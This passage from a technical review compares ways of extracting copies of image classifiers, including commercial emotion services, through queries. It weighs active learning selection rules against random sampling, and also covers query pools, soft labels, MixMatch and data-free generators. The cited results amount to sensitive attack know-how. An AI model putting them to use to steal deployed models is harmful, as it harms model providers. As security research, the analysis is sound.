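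The simpler rules ranked differently than they had in Pal and colleagues' table. K-centre, which was reliable there, scored 13 points below random sampling when the attacker used CIFAR-10 photographs to copy the digit classifier, while entropy scored 10 points above random sampling. With the pretrained ResNet-18, all four simple rules scored between 69.92% and 70.67%, about the same as random sampling.

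Marich may also have benefited from tuning. Karmakar and Basu searched for a good seed size, batch size and number of rounds in each experiment, but describe no similar search for the rival rules. They also trained the substitutes for only three to ten epochs (passes over the labelled data) per round, compared with up to 1,000 in ActiveThief. If the substitutes had not finished learning, some of the gap could reflect how quickly each set of queries can be learned, and longer training might shrink it.

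Karmakar and Basu report agreement with the victim model that ranges from about equal to that of rival methods to roughly 30% better. Their tables cover only one query budget per attack, so we cannot tell from them how many labels selection saved.

### Experiments in which random sampling wins

*Army of Thieves*, also from 2023, contains the clearest evidence against uncertainty sampling. With 30,000 queries, the same number as the committee attack, Jindal and colleagues found that random sampling beat ActiveThief's entropy rule on all four tasks, in both accuracy and agreement. On CIFAR-10, random sampling reached 75.64% accuracy and the entropy rule reached 74.21%.

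The table below gives agreement. The first three columns are for a single ResNet-34. The fourth is the best result for the ResNet-34 inside the committee, and the last is for the vote of all five members, with queries chosen by consensus entropy.

| Victim's task | Random | Entropy | K-centre | ResNet-34 in committee | Committee vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 76.88% | 75.26% | 75.71% | 75.33% | 82.97% |
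| CIFAR-100 | 42.78% | 40.80% | 42.77% | 44.36% | 49.90% |
| Caltech-256 | 61.17% | 56.28% | 61.19% | 61.93% | 64.92% |
| CUBS-200 (birds) | 36.90% | 32.05% | 37.68% | 39.16% | 41.68% |

Entropy trailed random sampling by 1.6 to 4.9 points. K-centre was within about a point of random sampling on every dataset and practically identical to it on CIFAR-100 and Caltech-256. Jindal and colleagues report no repeated runs, so K-centre's small differences could easily be chance. Entropy's deficits on Caltech-256 and the bird species are harder to attribute to chance.

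The committee's vote beats random sampling by 3.8 to 7.1 points, but most of this advantage seems to come from voting and from the stronger members, because the comparison is between five networks and one. The ResNet-34 inside the committee gives a closer test of selection, since it learned from the queries the committee chose. It beat the ResNet-34 trained on randomly chosen images on three tasks and lost on CIFAR-10, with an average lead of only 0.8 points. Even this lead may be overstated, because the committee column gives the network's best result. Training the same five networks on randomly chosen images would have shown how much selection contributed, but the paper doesn't include that test.

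One comparison in *Army of Thieves* does hold the committee fixed. When Jindal and colleagues added K-centre to a version of the attack that used semi-supervised learning, agreement rose from 42.19% to 50.17% on the bird species and from 63.03% to 69.65% on Caltech-256, but fell by about a point on each of the other two tasks. So the choice of queries can matter a great deal, at least for victims with hundreds of classes. However, this comparison is between two selection rules and doesn't show how much either improves on random sampling.

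The main evidence from commercial services comes from Liang and colleagues, who in 2023 used K-centre to copy facial-emotion classifiers sold by Microsoft and Amazon. The classifiers returned confidence scores for each emotion. The attacker chose queries from 80% of a public face dataset, either RAFDB or EXPW, and sent between 16 and 128 batches of 64. The test images came from the other 20%. The table shows K-centre's agreement minus random sampling's, in percentage points.

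| Service and pool | 1,024 queries | 2,048 | 4,096 | 6,144 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, RAFDB | −0.29 | −0.11 | +0.26 | +0.19 | +0.80 |
| Microsoft, EXPW | −1.38 | −1.43 | −0.34 | −0.65 | −0.53 |
| Amazon, RAFDB | −1.38 | −1.04 | −0.60 | −0.76 | +0.12 |

K-centre did worse than random selection in 11 of the 15 comparisons, by about half a point on average over all 15. Liang and colleagues give a spread for each result, mostly between 0.1 and 0.8 points, so many of the individual differences are too small to interpret. But on EXPW, K-centre did worse at every budget. Its 2,048 queries did only as well as about 1,480 random ones, so using K-centre wasted more than a quarter of the attacker's queries.

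The one clear gain was only 0.80 points, against Microsoft's service with 8,192 queries. But random sampling was improving so slowly by then that it would have needed about 11,000 queries to catch up, so selection saved about 25% of the queries. This is similar to the better results in ActiveThief, although the estimate is very rough because random sampling's results had a spread of 0.39 points.

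Liang and colleagues conclude that attackers should not use active learning against real services. Their results support this for K-centre on face images, but they did not test other selection rules or try active learning on the text services they studied. The RAFDB pool also had only about 12,200 images. With 8,192 queries, both methods send two-thirds of the pool, so they train on many of the same images and cannot differ much. The services may also have changed since 2023.

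### What newer comparisons change

In *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025), Oliynyk and colleagues found larger gains than Liang and colleagues did, but not at every budget. They copied three CIFAR-10 classifiers that returned hard labels, using a pretrained ResNet-18 as the substitute. They chose queries from a pool of 45,000 diffusion-generated images with a modified version of ActiveThief's selection method. The table shows how many points of agreement this method gained over random sampling.

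| Victim | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet (a smaller network) | −1.77 | −0.16 | +3.28 | +1.23 |
| ResNet-34, trained from scratch | +1.92 | +3.14 | +5.15 | +2.60 |
| ResNet-34, pretrained | +1.08 | −2.15 | +4.98 | +4.46 |

At 1,000 and 5,000 queries, selection hurt in three of six cases, and the average gain was below half a point. At 10,000 queries and above, it helped every time, by 3.6 points on average. This roughly matches the commercial results, where K-centre also did worst with the smallest budgets. It fits less well with the Marich results, where the largest lead came with fewer than 2,000 queries. The results also show that pretraining the substitute does not always remove the benefit of selection, although the last row of the Marich table might suggest that it does.

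The direction of these gains is more certain than their size. Against the pretrained ResNet-34, agreement with random sampling fell from 72.14% at 5,000 queries to 70.63% at 10,000 and 69.16% at 20,000, so part of the lead for selected queries came from the baseline getting worse.

Against the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, 10,000 selected images gave 78.55% agreement, while the whole pool of 45,000 gave only 77.28%. Taken literally, these figures mean that selection saved more than three-quarters of the labels. The other 35,000 generated images may have done more harm than good. But Oliynyk and colleagues report no repeated runs for these results, and tuning the seed size and number of rounds may have given selection more chances than random sampling to get a lucky result.

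The gains were smaller with real photographs. Oliynyk and colleagues also tried altering images adversarially, both alone and together with active learning, and for real photographs they report the best of the three techniques. Comparing that with random sampling for the ResNet-34 trained from scratch gives:

| Pool | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (the victim's own kind of data) | +1.73 | +0.66 | +0.92 | +0.49 |
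| CINIC-10 (similar but harder photographs) | +0.50 | +0.79 | +1.26 | +1.17 |

By the same straight-line method, 10,000 optimised queries from CINIC-10 matched about 14,500 random ones, a saving of 31%, and 10,000 from CIFAR-10 matched about 16,600, a saving of 40%. These figures take the best of three techniques, so active learning alone may have saved less. Still, they again show that a lead of about one point can equal thousands of queries once the gains from random sampling have slowed.

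The disagreements between these experiments are hard to resolve because the experiments differ in so many ways at once. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found the same problem across the field. Few papers stated explicitly what their attacker knew and could do, and some ran experiments that did not match the attacker they described. Only a small fraction of the attacks could be compared with one another, and a quarter of the attacker configurations appeared in only one or two papers each.

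Pal and colleagues and Jindal and colleagues tested K-centre under unusually similar conditions. Their experiments match on the three criteria the review uses to sort attacks: the attacker had unrelated ImageNet photographs, the victim returned hard labels, and the substitute had the victim's architecture. Both also copied a CIFAR-10 classifier with 30,000 queries. K-centre beat random sampling by 1.44 points in the first experiment and lost by 1.17 in the second. The victims were different networks, and the second pool was about 12 times larger, so either difference could explain the reversal. Chance could also explain it, since neither paper repeated its runs.

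## Why does random sampling sometimes do as well or better?

Random sampling doesn't depend on the substitute, so a poor substitute cannot skew the choice of queries. It also draws items in the same proportions as the pool, and the resulting labels suit any model the attacker later trains. An attacker who uses a selection rule gives up these advantages for labels that should each improve the substitute more. This can be a bad trade for several reasons.

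### A weak substitute ranks the pool badly

Most selection rules rely on the current substitute's predictions, which are poor when it has been trained on few labels. *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation* (Lüth, Bungert and colleagues, 2023) describes the "cold start problem", in which active learning does worse than random sampling, mostly when labels are scarce.

Active learning can also fail to recover from an unlucky initial sample. Suppose a victim takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs "yes" above 0.6 and between 0.10 and 0.15, and "no" elsewhere. The substitute assigns each input the label of the nearest labelled point, and the attacker always queries between neighbouring points with different labels. A random seed of 20 points misses the short interval 36% of the time. When that happens, the substitute predicts "no" everywhere below about 0.6, so the attacker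 sends the remaining queries near 0.6 and the substitute stays wrong on 5% of inputs. An attacker who sends 100 random queries misses the interval only 0.6% of the time.

Liang and colleagues suggest that K-centre did badly on commercial services because of a cold start. They argue that the attacker had used up the queries by the time the substitute model could represent faces well. This fits the results on Microsoft's service with the EXPW pool, where K-centre's deficit was smaller at larger budgets. But K-centre never caught up there, and Liang and colleagues did not test the explanation separately.

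The number of labels per class may matter more than the total. Lüth and colleagues start most of their experiments with 5, 25 or 100 labels per class. The committee attack by Jindal and colleagues began with 2,700 random labels, an average of 270 per class for CIFAR-10, 27 for CIFAR-100, 14 for the bird species and 11 for Caltech-256. Their entropy baseline trailed random sampling least on CIFAR-10 and most on the birds and Caltech-256. If the baseline began with the same number of labels, this is roughly the pattern a cold start would produce. But four results are too few to establish that a cold start was the cause, and entropy did worse than random sampling even with 270 labels per class.

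### With few labels, typical examples teach more

Unreliable uncertainty scores don't fully explain why uncertainty sampling can do badly with few labels. In *Active Learning on a Budget*, Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022) trained one network on all of CIFAR-10 and used its margins to choose which items to label for a second network, which started with ten labels and received ten more per round. Choosing the items with the smallest margins worked even worse than ordinary uncertainty sampling. They think the ordinary scores may do less harm because their unreliability makes the choice closer to random. An attacker with a very small budget might therefore gain nothing from knowing the victim's own uncertainty.

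Their explanation is that a learner should master the easy, common inputs before the difficult ones. They model this with two regions of inputs that the learner has to learn separately. In one of their examples, 80% of inputs are in the easy region, and the total error is

$$E=0.8\,e^{-m_1}+0.2\,e^{-0.1m_2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the numbers of labels from the easy and hard regions. With $m$ random labels, $m_1=0.8m$ and $m_2=0.2m$ on average. A little extra labelling in the easy region then reduces the error at a rate of $0.8e^{-0.8m}$, compared with $0.02e^{-0.02m}$ in the hard region. At $m=1$ the easy region gives 18 times the benefit, while at $m=10$ the hard region gives 61 times the benefit. The best choice switches at about $m=4.7$. Real learners need far more labels than this, but Hacohen and colleagues found the same reversal in neural networks.

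TypiClust is a rule designed for small budgets. It trains a network on the pool without any labels, clusters the pool using the network's features, and queries the most typical item from each of the largest clusters that have no label yet. An item is typical if its 20 nearest neighbours are close to it. With one to five new labels per class in each round, TypiClust clearly beat random sampling on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, while the uncertainty rules and K-centre did no better than random. TypiClust fell behind with large budgets.

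*How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) chooses the kind of rule for a given budget by comparing a small-budget rule and a large-budget rule with random sampling. It also reverses TypiClust to pick atypical items, and this version beats random sampling on CIFAR-10 once the budget is large.

TypiClust needs no answers from the victim, so an attacker could use it to choose even the seed. But these experiments drew the pool from the task's own data, and the benefit may not carry over to a pool of unrelated images. For example, the most typical photograph in ImageNet is probably not a useful query for a digit classifier.

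### Points near the boundary can mislead even when the labels are clean

*Margin-based sampling in high dimensions* (Țifrea, Clarysse and Yang, 2022) proves that margin sampling can do worse than random sampling even when every label is correct and the learner measures distance from the true boundary, so neither wrong labels nor a cold start can explain the result. The proof applies to logistic regression with far fewer labels than input features, when the learner chooses most of the examples it gets labelled and many pool items lie fairly close to the boundary.

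As a simplified example, suppose the victim's answer depends on the sign of one feature, and 999 other features are noise with a standard deviation of 1. With 100 labels, logistic regression learns weights that point roughly towards the average of the examples, with signs flipped for those labelled "no". The noise features in that average have a combined length of about $\sqrt{999/100}\approx3.2$, however close the examples are to the boundary. The useful feature's value in that average is the examples' average distance from the boundary. If that distance is 1 for random examples, the substitute correctly classifies a new input at distance 1 about 62% of the time. If the attacker instead selects examples at distance 0.1, the figure falls to about 51%.

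Țifrea and colleagues found that margin sampling did worse than random sampling at small budgets on a wide range of real datasets, from finance to histology. Starting with a larger set of randomly chosen labelled examples narrowed the gap. Margin sampling did better when labels greatly outnumbered features, as the theory for halfspaces would suggest. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' extraction of a linear digit model meets that condition, with about 900 queries and only 64 features. A linear substitute trained on 1,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels would not, because each photograph has 3,072 input values. Neural networks do not treat each pixel as a separate linear feature, so we cannot tell from the proof what happens in most image attacks.

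### Outliers in an unrelated pool

When the pool has little to do with the victim's task, the substitute may be most uncertain about images that resemble none of the victim's classes. The victim still assigns each of these images to a class, but those labels may be of little use for learning how it classifies the inputs it was built for.

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* gives the example of a boundary that is a straight line through the origin. An attacker who knows this form needs only two points to find the line. If the boundary bends once on each side of the region that matters, the attacker needs at least six points to learn all of it, or at least ten if it bends more often. The extra queries don't improve the copy's performance on the task, and the copy uses some of its capacity to learn these irrelevant parts of the boundary.

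The example uses no selection rule, but uncertainty sampling could increase the waste by sending more queries where the boundary is complicated. Jindal and colleagues argue that a single substitute may select noisy items that harm its training.

A larger pool could add to the problem. With the same total budget, Jindal and colleagues selected about 0.2% of 1.2 million images in each round, while the ActiveThief attacker selected about 2% of 100,000. Selecting a smaller fraction means selecting more extreme items, which may be why entropy did worse in the experiment with the larger pool. K-centre would be less affected because it avoids choosing many items with the same mixture of predictions, and it roughly matched random sampling in that experiment. This explanation is a guess, because Jindal and colleagues did not vary the pool size. If it is right, scoring only a random part of the pool,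 which some attacks do to save computation, may also improve the queries.

### Unbalanced classes

Active learning can select too many examples from a few classes. Uncertainty sampling tends to pick examples from the classes that the substitute confuses most, which leaves fewer queries for the rest. Hacohen and colleagues found that, at very small budgets, the class proportions in TypiClust's selections were considerably closer to the whole dataset's than those in the other rules' selections, which may be part of TypiClust's advantage.

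Random sampling can also be unbalanced, because it reproduces any imbalance in the pool. Lüth and colleagues argue that active learning should have an advantage on such data, since random sampling rarely finds the rare classes, but the evidence is less clear. Munjal, Hayat and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust and Reproducible Active Learning Using Neural Networks*, tested an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100 whose largest class was about 4.5 times as common as its smallest. Random sampling had the highest average accuracy in the first two rounds, and a rule based on uncertainty overtook it in the last round.

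In extraction, the imbalance that matters is in the victim's answers, which the attacker cannot see in advance. SwiftThief's selection rule directly targets rare answers and added 1.3 points of accuracy on average. This is some evidence that balance helps, although the rule also changes which images the attacker queries within each class.

Class imbalance can also grow after the last query. After spending their query budget, Jindal and colleagues had the committee label more images and trained on those it was most confident about. This raised agreement from 82.97% to 83.62% on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 64.92% to 63.03% on Caltech-256. They suspect class imbalance caused the drop, because the committee was confident about only some of the 256 classes. For the bird victim, almost all the classes with many self-labelled images were ones for which the attacker already had many of the victim's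 labels.

### Labels chosen for one substitute may not suit another

Chandrasekaran and colleagues warn that actively chosen data depends on the kind of model used to select it. With a linear substitute, for instance, the attacker queries along a flat boundary. If the victim's real boundary curves away from it, many of those labels will be of little use for training a more flexible model later.

This matters because attackers usually don't know the victim's architecture. They may start with a small network and then want to replace it with a larger one. If they used the small network to select queries, they may have to collect new labels for the larger one. Random queries avoid this problem because they aren't chosen to suit either network.

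The direct evidence is weak, because the late drops in accuracy among the *Army of Thieves* committee were small and could also have come from ordinary variation in training.

Munjal and colleagues tested whether selected data suits only the network that selected it. They used VGG16 to choose CIFAR-10 images, then trained other networks on them. If the idea were right, the images chosen by the K-centre method should have helped VGG16 most. With 30% of the images labelled, VGG16 reached 79.9% accuracy on the K-centre images and 80.3% on random ones. A ResNet-18 trained with the Adam optimiser reached 78.8% on the same K-centre images and 77.3% on random ones. With stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam, it reached 84.0% and 84.1%. The value of the selected images therefore depended on the network and the training method, but moving them to another network did not consistently reduce it.

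### Better training can remove the gain

Random sampling can look weak because researchers trained the baseline badly. Munjal and colleagues note that two earlier papers reported accuracies 13 points apart for random sampling under the same settings. In their own comparison, they trained 25 networks for each selection rule, with five starting points for each of five random seed sets. No rule was significantly better than random sampling on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The standard deviation in accuracy between runs was 1 to 2.5 points, as large as many of the gains reported for extraction.

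Munjal and colleagues then improved the training by altering the images more aggressively and averaging several versions of the network's weights. With random sampling and 20% of CIFAR-10 labelled, this gave 86.18% accuracy, compared with 82.61% for ordinary training with twice as many labels. The differences between selection rules also became negligible. On ImageNet, K-centre and another rule still beat random sampling by 0.2 to 1.3 points with the improved training, but this result comes from a single run.

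Lüth and colleagues also found that, with modest tuning, random sampling beat the published results of several newer selection rules. They conclude that a rule has no practical value if adjusting the learning rate or pretraining the network once would remove its advantage.

Extraction results partly support this view. Using a pretrained substitute removed most of Marich's lead over random sampling. But in the 2025 experiments by Oliynyk and colleagues, active selection still helped a pretrained substitute at the larger budgets. It hurt in half of the cases at smaller budgets, so pretraining did not reliably prevent a cold start.

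### A victim is not a human annotator

Most active learning research assumes human annotators. They can reject a meaningless image, which limits the damage from outliers, but a victim model returns an answer anyway, and the attacker pays for it.

A victim model also labels more consistently than people, who make mistakes, especially on the ambiguous items that uncertainty sampling selects. When Munjal and colleagues gave random labels to 20% of the selected items, accuracy fell from about 82.6% to 70.0% with ordinary training and 40% of CIFAR-10 labelled. An unprotected victim gives the same answer every time, so an attacker who wants to match the victim's answers should suffer less from label noise than an ordinary active learner. But consistent labels do not prevent the failure that Țifrea and colleagues describe, and the victim's answers to outliers can still be irrelevant.

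Active learning loses its advantage if the provider adds noise near the boundary. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested a linear victim that used slightly different random weights for every query, so its answers were fairly stable far from the boundary but nearly random close to it. The active algorithms sent most of their queries near the boundary and failed to extract the model. A passive learner that averaged random inputs according to their labels succeeded, reaching a geometric error of about 0.1 with at most 10,000 queries, although an error of 0.001 took about 10 million.

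### When selection should help

Some of the conditions that favour selection have direct support from extraction experiments. Others are inferences from theory or from ordinary active learning.

| Selection is more likely to help if... | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| the victim is linear and the budget is much larger than the number of features | Proved under assumptions; tested in ordinary active learning | Theory for halfspaces; Țifrea and colleagues' experiments |
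| the substitute is already fairly good when selection begins | Partly tested in extraction | Gains in all six of Oliynyk and colleagues' cases at 10,000 queries or more, but K-centre still lost on some commercial services |
| some of the victim's answers are rare and the rule looks for them | Partly tested in extraction | SwiftThief's average gain of 1.3 points |
| better training has not already removed most of the advantage | Tested in extraction, with mixed results | Marich's smaller lead with a pretrained substitute; Oliynyk and colleagues' continued gains |
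| the victim answers consistently near its boundary | Tested on linear victims | Chandrasekaran and colleagues' noise experiment |
| the pool contains few irrelevant outliers | Inferred | The straight-line example and the comparison of pool sizes |
| the final substitute resembles the one that chose the queries | Inferred | Chandrasekaran and colleagues' warning; weak evidence from the committee attack |

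An attacker may not be able to tell which of these conditions hold, because comparing several rules on a new task requires labels for the examples that each rule selects. Lüth and colleagues call this the validation paradox. An attacker with one budget and one victim usually has to choose a rule based on results from other models, and those results often disagree.

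## How much depends on the pool, the labels and the training method instead?

On CIFAR-10, K-centre raised ActiveThief's agreement with the victim by at most about two percentage points over random sampling. The same attack gained 13 points from soft labels instead of hard ones, and 74 points from querying photographs instead of noise. Choices like these often matter more than the selection rule, and they also affect how much a selection rule can add.

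### Is it the data or the choice of queries?

*Beyond Labeling Oracles*, by Avital Shafran and colleagues, argues that the attacker's data matters more than anything else. It defines an attacker by a supply of in-distribution data, a supply of unrelated data, and a policy for choosing queries from the two. Published attacks tend to differ in all three, so a good result attributed to the policy may come from good data instead.

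To measure the value of data alone, Shafran and colleagues gave the attacker a random part of the victim's own training set and no selection rule. The attacker collected soft labels for these items and trained a substitute on them. The experiments used CIFAR-10 and MNLI, a language task of classifying how the meanings of two sentences are related.

| Data queried | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, MNLI |
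|---|---|---|
| 10% of the training set | 79.21% | 77.85% |
| 50% of the training set | 92.09% | 81.94% |
| (the victim itself) | 95.54% | 83.64% |

The attacker could then add unrelated queries, such as random images or photographs from another dataset, until the total equalled the size of the training set. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with 1% of the training data improved by up to 50%, but one with half of it improved by no more than 1.4%.

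Unrelated queries help only if the victim's answers to them reveal something about how it treats in-distribution inputs. Shafran and colleagues tested this by altering the victim to return a made-up answer whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. Similar inputs tended to get the same made-up answer, so the attacker could not easily spot the substitution. Unrelated queries helped much less against this victim, and some copies did worse than if the attacker had sent only in-distribution data. The effect was weaker on the language task, where Wikipedia sentences and even strings of random words resemble the task's own data.

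Uncertainty sampling would probably work less well than random sampling against the altered victim, because items that confuse the substitute tend to confuse the victim too and so would trigger more of the invented answers. Shafran and colleagues did not run this comparison and tested little active selection. Their experiments include an attack that generates its own queries and the category-level policy from Knockoff Nets, but no uncertainty rule or K-centre.

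An appendix cites results from ordinary active learning on CIFAR-10, where the best methods improved accuracy by up to 7% when 5% of the data was labelled and by up to 5% when 10% was. Shafran and colleagues treat these gains as modest. But a five-point gain would take the attacker at 79.21% more than a third of the way to 92.09%, which otherwise takes five times as many labels. So the paper makes a strong case that data matters, but a weaker one that the choice of queries doesn't matter once the data is fixed.

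### The choice of pool

Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, copied a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.5% accuracy using three different pools:

| Pool | Accuracy of the best copy |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs of other objects) | 93.5% |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 66.6% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 37.2% |

CIFAR-100 is an unusually good substitute for CIFAR-10 training data because both come from the same larger collection of images. The pool matters less when the task is easy. When Truong and colleagues attacked a victim trained on house numbers, even random inputs produced a copy with over 84% accuracy.

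A pool's usefulness depends on more than similarity. Pal and colleagues also used CIFAR-10 as the pool instead of ImageNet and got consistently lower agreement, which they attributed to CIFAR-10's smaller variety.

The pool made a large difference on commercial services too. Liang and colleagues used each of four face datasets to copy Amazon's facial-emotion classifier, then tested the copies across datasets. On RAFDB images, the copy trained on RAFDB agreed with the service 63.53% of the time, compared with 57.38% for EXPW, 48.34% for FER+ and 33.64% for KDEF. FER+ and KDEF are about the same size, so the number of queries does not explain the gap between them. A likelier reason is that the people photographed for KDEF had been told to exaggerate their expressions. In the same study, choosing queries with K-centre changed agreement by less than 1.5 percentage points in either direction.

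An attacker may not notice that a pool is poor. The copy trained on KDEF agreed with Amazon's service on 77.78% of held-out KDEF images, the highest figure for any of the four datasets on its own images. An attacker who tested each copy only on images like those used to train it would have chosen KDEF, the dataset that worked worst on other images. A selection rule can't correct this, because it can only rank the images in the pool.

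### Soft labels and hard labels

Soft labels saved far more queries in ActiveThief than selection did. Pal and colleagues compared the two kinds of label using 10,000 queries and the best selection rule for each task:

| Victim's task | Agreement, hard labels | Agreement, soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.80% | 98.61% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 64.20% | 77.29% |
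| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 72.71% | 86.90% |

With hard labels, K-centre would have needed about 28,600 queries to reach 77.29% on CIFAR-10. Soft labels therefore reduced the number of queries by about 65%, whereas using K-centre instead of random sampling reduced it by only about 4% at this budget. On traffic signs, no selection rule reached 86.90% with hard labels, even with 30,000 queries.

Shafran and colleagues seem to contradict this. When their attacker queried only the victim's training data, the substitute learned at about the same speed and reached nearly the same accuracy with soft labels, hard labels or the dataset's true labels. They conclude that the victim is essentially a "labeling oracle", a source of labels that reveals little else.

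The two results are compatible because a soft label adds much to a hard label only when the victim spreads its probability over several classes. If the victim gives "cat" a probability of 99% for one of its own training photographs of a cat, the soft label carries almost the same information as the hard one. If it gives a photograph of a piano 40% truck, 35% ship and 25% aeroplane, the soft label shows how the victim relates the piano to three classes, while the hard label is only "truck". Pal and colleagues sent the victim photographs that mostly had nothing to do with its task, so they got many soft labels of the second kind.

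An appendix to *Beyond Labeling Oracles* supports this explanation. These are accuracies for CIFAR-10 attackers who supplemented some training data with other images:

| Attacker's queries | Hard labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the training set, plus random images | 26.43% | 47.24% |
| 1% of the training set, plus house numbers | 68.14% | 75.33% |
| 10% of the training set, plus random images | 81.31% | 82.56% |

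Soft labels added 21 points for the attacker with the worst data and about one point for the attacker with the best.

The finding that the victim's labels are no better than true labels also depends on the set-up. A well-trained classifier gets nearly all of its own training images right, so its hard labels for them nearly match the true ones. Shafran and colleagues measured accuracy, but an attacker who wants high agreement with the victim needs to learn its mistakes, which true labels don't contain.

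Jagielski and colleagues found that the victim's labels gave a small advantage even in accuracy. Their victim had been trained on a billion Instagram images, and the attacker used its soft labels for 10% of ImageNet, about 130,000 images. The larger of two substitutes had the true class among its top five predictions 84.81% of the time, compared with 83.50% when trained on ImageNet's own labels. This result also roughly fits the view of the victim as a labeling oracle, though its labels were slightly more useful than the originals.

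The probabilities need not be exact to be useful. Google's emotion service reports one of five verbal levels, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", instead of a number. Liang and colleagues imitated this by rounding other companies' scores to a few values. Agreement with Amazon's service fell by 0.5 to 2.8 points, and agreement with Face++, a Chinese service, changed by between −1.0 and +0.4 points.

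### Semi-supervised learning

With semi-supervised learning, the attacker also trains on the pool items they never send to the victim. In MixMatch, the method that Jagielski and colleagues used, the substitute model predicts labels for these images and trains on them along with the victim's answers. MixMatch also blends images and their labels, so a mixture of 70% cat photograph and 30% truck photograph gets a label of 70% cat and 30% truck.

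Jagielski and colleagues gave the attacker the victim's training images without their labels. The attacker queried the victim on a few of them and used the rest as unlabelled data. The table shows agreement with the victim.

| Queries | House numbers, ordinary training | House numbers, MixMatch | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, MixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 79.48% | 96.38% | 53.61% | 88.79% |
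| 1,000 | 89.87% | 97.45% | 73.96% | 91.39% |
| 4,000 | 94.71% | 97.61% | 87.37% | 93.99% |

On both tasks, 250 queries with MixMatch beat 4,000 without it, so the attacker needed at least 94% fewer labels. No selection rule has come close to that reduction on an image classifier. But the attacker had tens of thousands of unlabelled images from exactly the right distribution, and Shafran and colleagues say this advantage explains most successful attacks.

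Semi-supervised learning can reduce the benefit of active learning because both make up for a shortage of labels. A substitute that has already learned most of what it can from the pool gains less from better queries. An attacker can still combine the two by choosing which items to label and also training on the rest, but Jagielski and colleagues did not test this.

Jindal and colleagues did combine them, but with a much less suitable pool. Their committee of five networks labelled some of the remaining ImageNet photographs itself. It labelled a photograph only if all five networks predicted the same class with at least 90% confidence and at most one network's prediction changed when the photograph was mirrored. The attacker kept up to 100 of these photographs per class and trained the committee on heavily altered versions of them, along with the photographs the victim had labelled.

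When queries were chosen by consensus entropy, the step that lowered agreement on Caltech-256 raised it by 1.9 points on CIFAR-100. When they were chosen by label disagreement, the same step raised agreement by 1.9 points on CIFAR-100 and lowered it by 2.9 points on the bird species. The pool probably explains much of the contrast with MixMatch, because every unlabelled image in Jagielski and colleagues' experiment belonged to one of the victim's classes. A photograph of a piano does not belong to any of 200 bird species, so the committee's guess about it can only reinforce how the committee already classifies pianos.

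Adding K-centre more than made up for the loss on Caltech-256. But Jindal and colleagues do not report results for K-centre without the semi-supervised step, so we can't tell whether the improvement came from K-centre alone or from combining the two techniques.

On commercial services, Liang and colleagues found smaller gains from MixMatch than Jagielski and colleagues had. Agreement rose by an average of 1.1 to 1.4 points against Microsoft's emotion classifier and 5.9 against Amazon's. Even so, MixMatch did as well with 1,024 queries as training without it did with about 1,670 against Microsoft (on RAFDB) and about 1,970 against Amazon, or 39% and 48% fewer queries.

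Liang and colleagues suggest that the earlier gains were larger partly because the victim was a one-layer network. This seems to be a mistake, because the CIFAR-10 victim in that experiment was a deep convolutional network. A simpler explanation is that ordinary training already did well against Microsoft's service, reaching about 69% agreement with 256 queries, compared with 54% with 250 queries on CIFAR-10.

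MixMatch can also make the copy less useful to attackers who want to fool the victim. Liang and colleagues found that, with 2,048 queries to Amazon's service, using MixMatch reduced how often the copy and the victim gave the same answer to adversarial examples from 18.6% to 15.7%. They think that blending images smooths the copy's decision boundary, so it misses the sharp bends in the victim's boundary that adversarial examples exploit.

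Routine training decisions can have effects as large as these. In the same study, changing the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights, from stochastic gradient descent to AdamW raised agreement with Amazon's emotion service from 56.06% to 64.15%. The language model XLNet reached 84.50% agreement with Amazon's text-sentiment service when it was pretrained and 36.39% when it started from random weights, though pretraining made little difference for faces.

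Evidence on the substitute's architecture is less consistent. Liang and colleagues found that most modern networks worked about equally well as substitutes. But when Pal and colleagues copied a small traffic-sign network using the whole public pool, a substitute of the same depth reached 95.02% agreement and a deeper one only 86.88%.

### Generated queries

Truong and colleagues designed an attack for cases where no suitable pool exists. A generator network turns random noise into images. The substitute is trained to match the victim's outputs on these images, while the generator is trained to produce images on which the two models' outputs differ. This is active learning by query synthesis, because the generator targets the substitute's current errors.

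To improve the generator, the attacker has to know how small changes to an image would affect the victim's answer. Without the victim's parameters, they have to estimate this by sending slightly altered copies of each image, which takes extra queries. The attack reached 99% of the victim's accuracy on house numbers with 2 million queries and 92% on CIFAR-10 with 20 million, or 400 for each image in the victim's training set. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed attacks on image classifiers and found that most used between 0.01 and 1 query per training image, while those using millions of generated queries needed at least 100. So aiming each query at a disagreement does not make up for starting without realistic images.

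Later attacks need fewer queries. Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025), in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, train two substitutes and a generator that produces images on which they disagree, much as in query by committee. The attacker can calculate everything the generator needs from the substitutes, so hard labels are enough and no queries are needed to estimate it. Their copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached about 75% accuracy after 2 million queries and 85.24% after 10 million. In the same experiments, Truong and colleagues' method reached 59.09% after 30 million, far below the original result, so these query counts depend heavily on the set-up.

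Without real images to test the copy on, the attacker also can't measure its accuracy, so they can't tell when to stop. Nguyen and colleagues report that the copy from an earlier attack had 51.43% accuracy after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% after 8.8 million.

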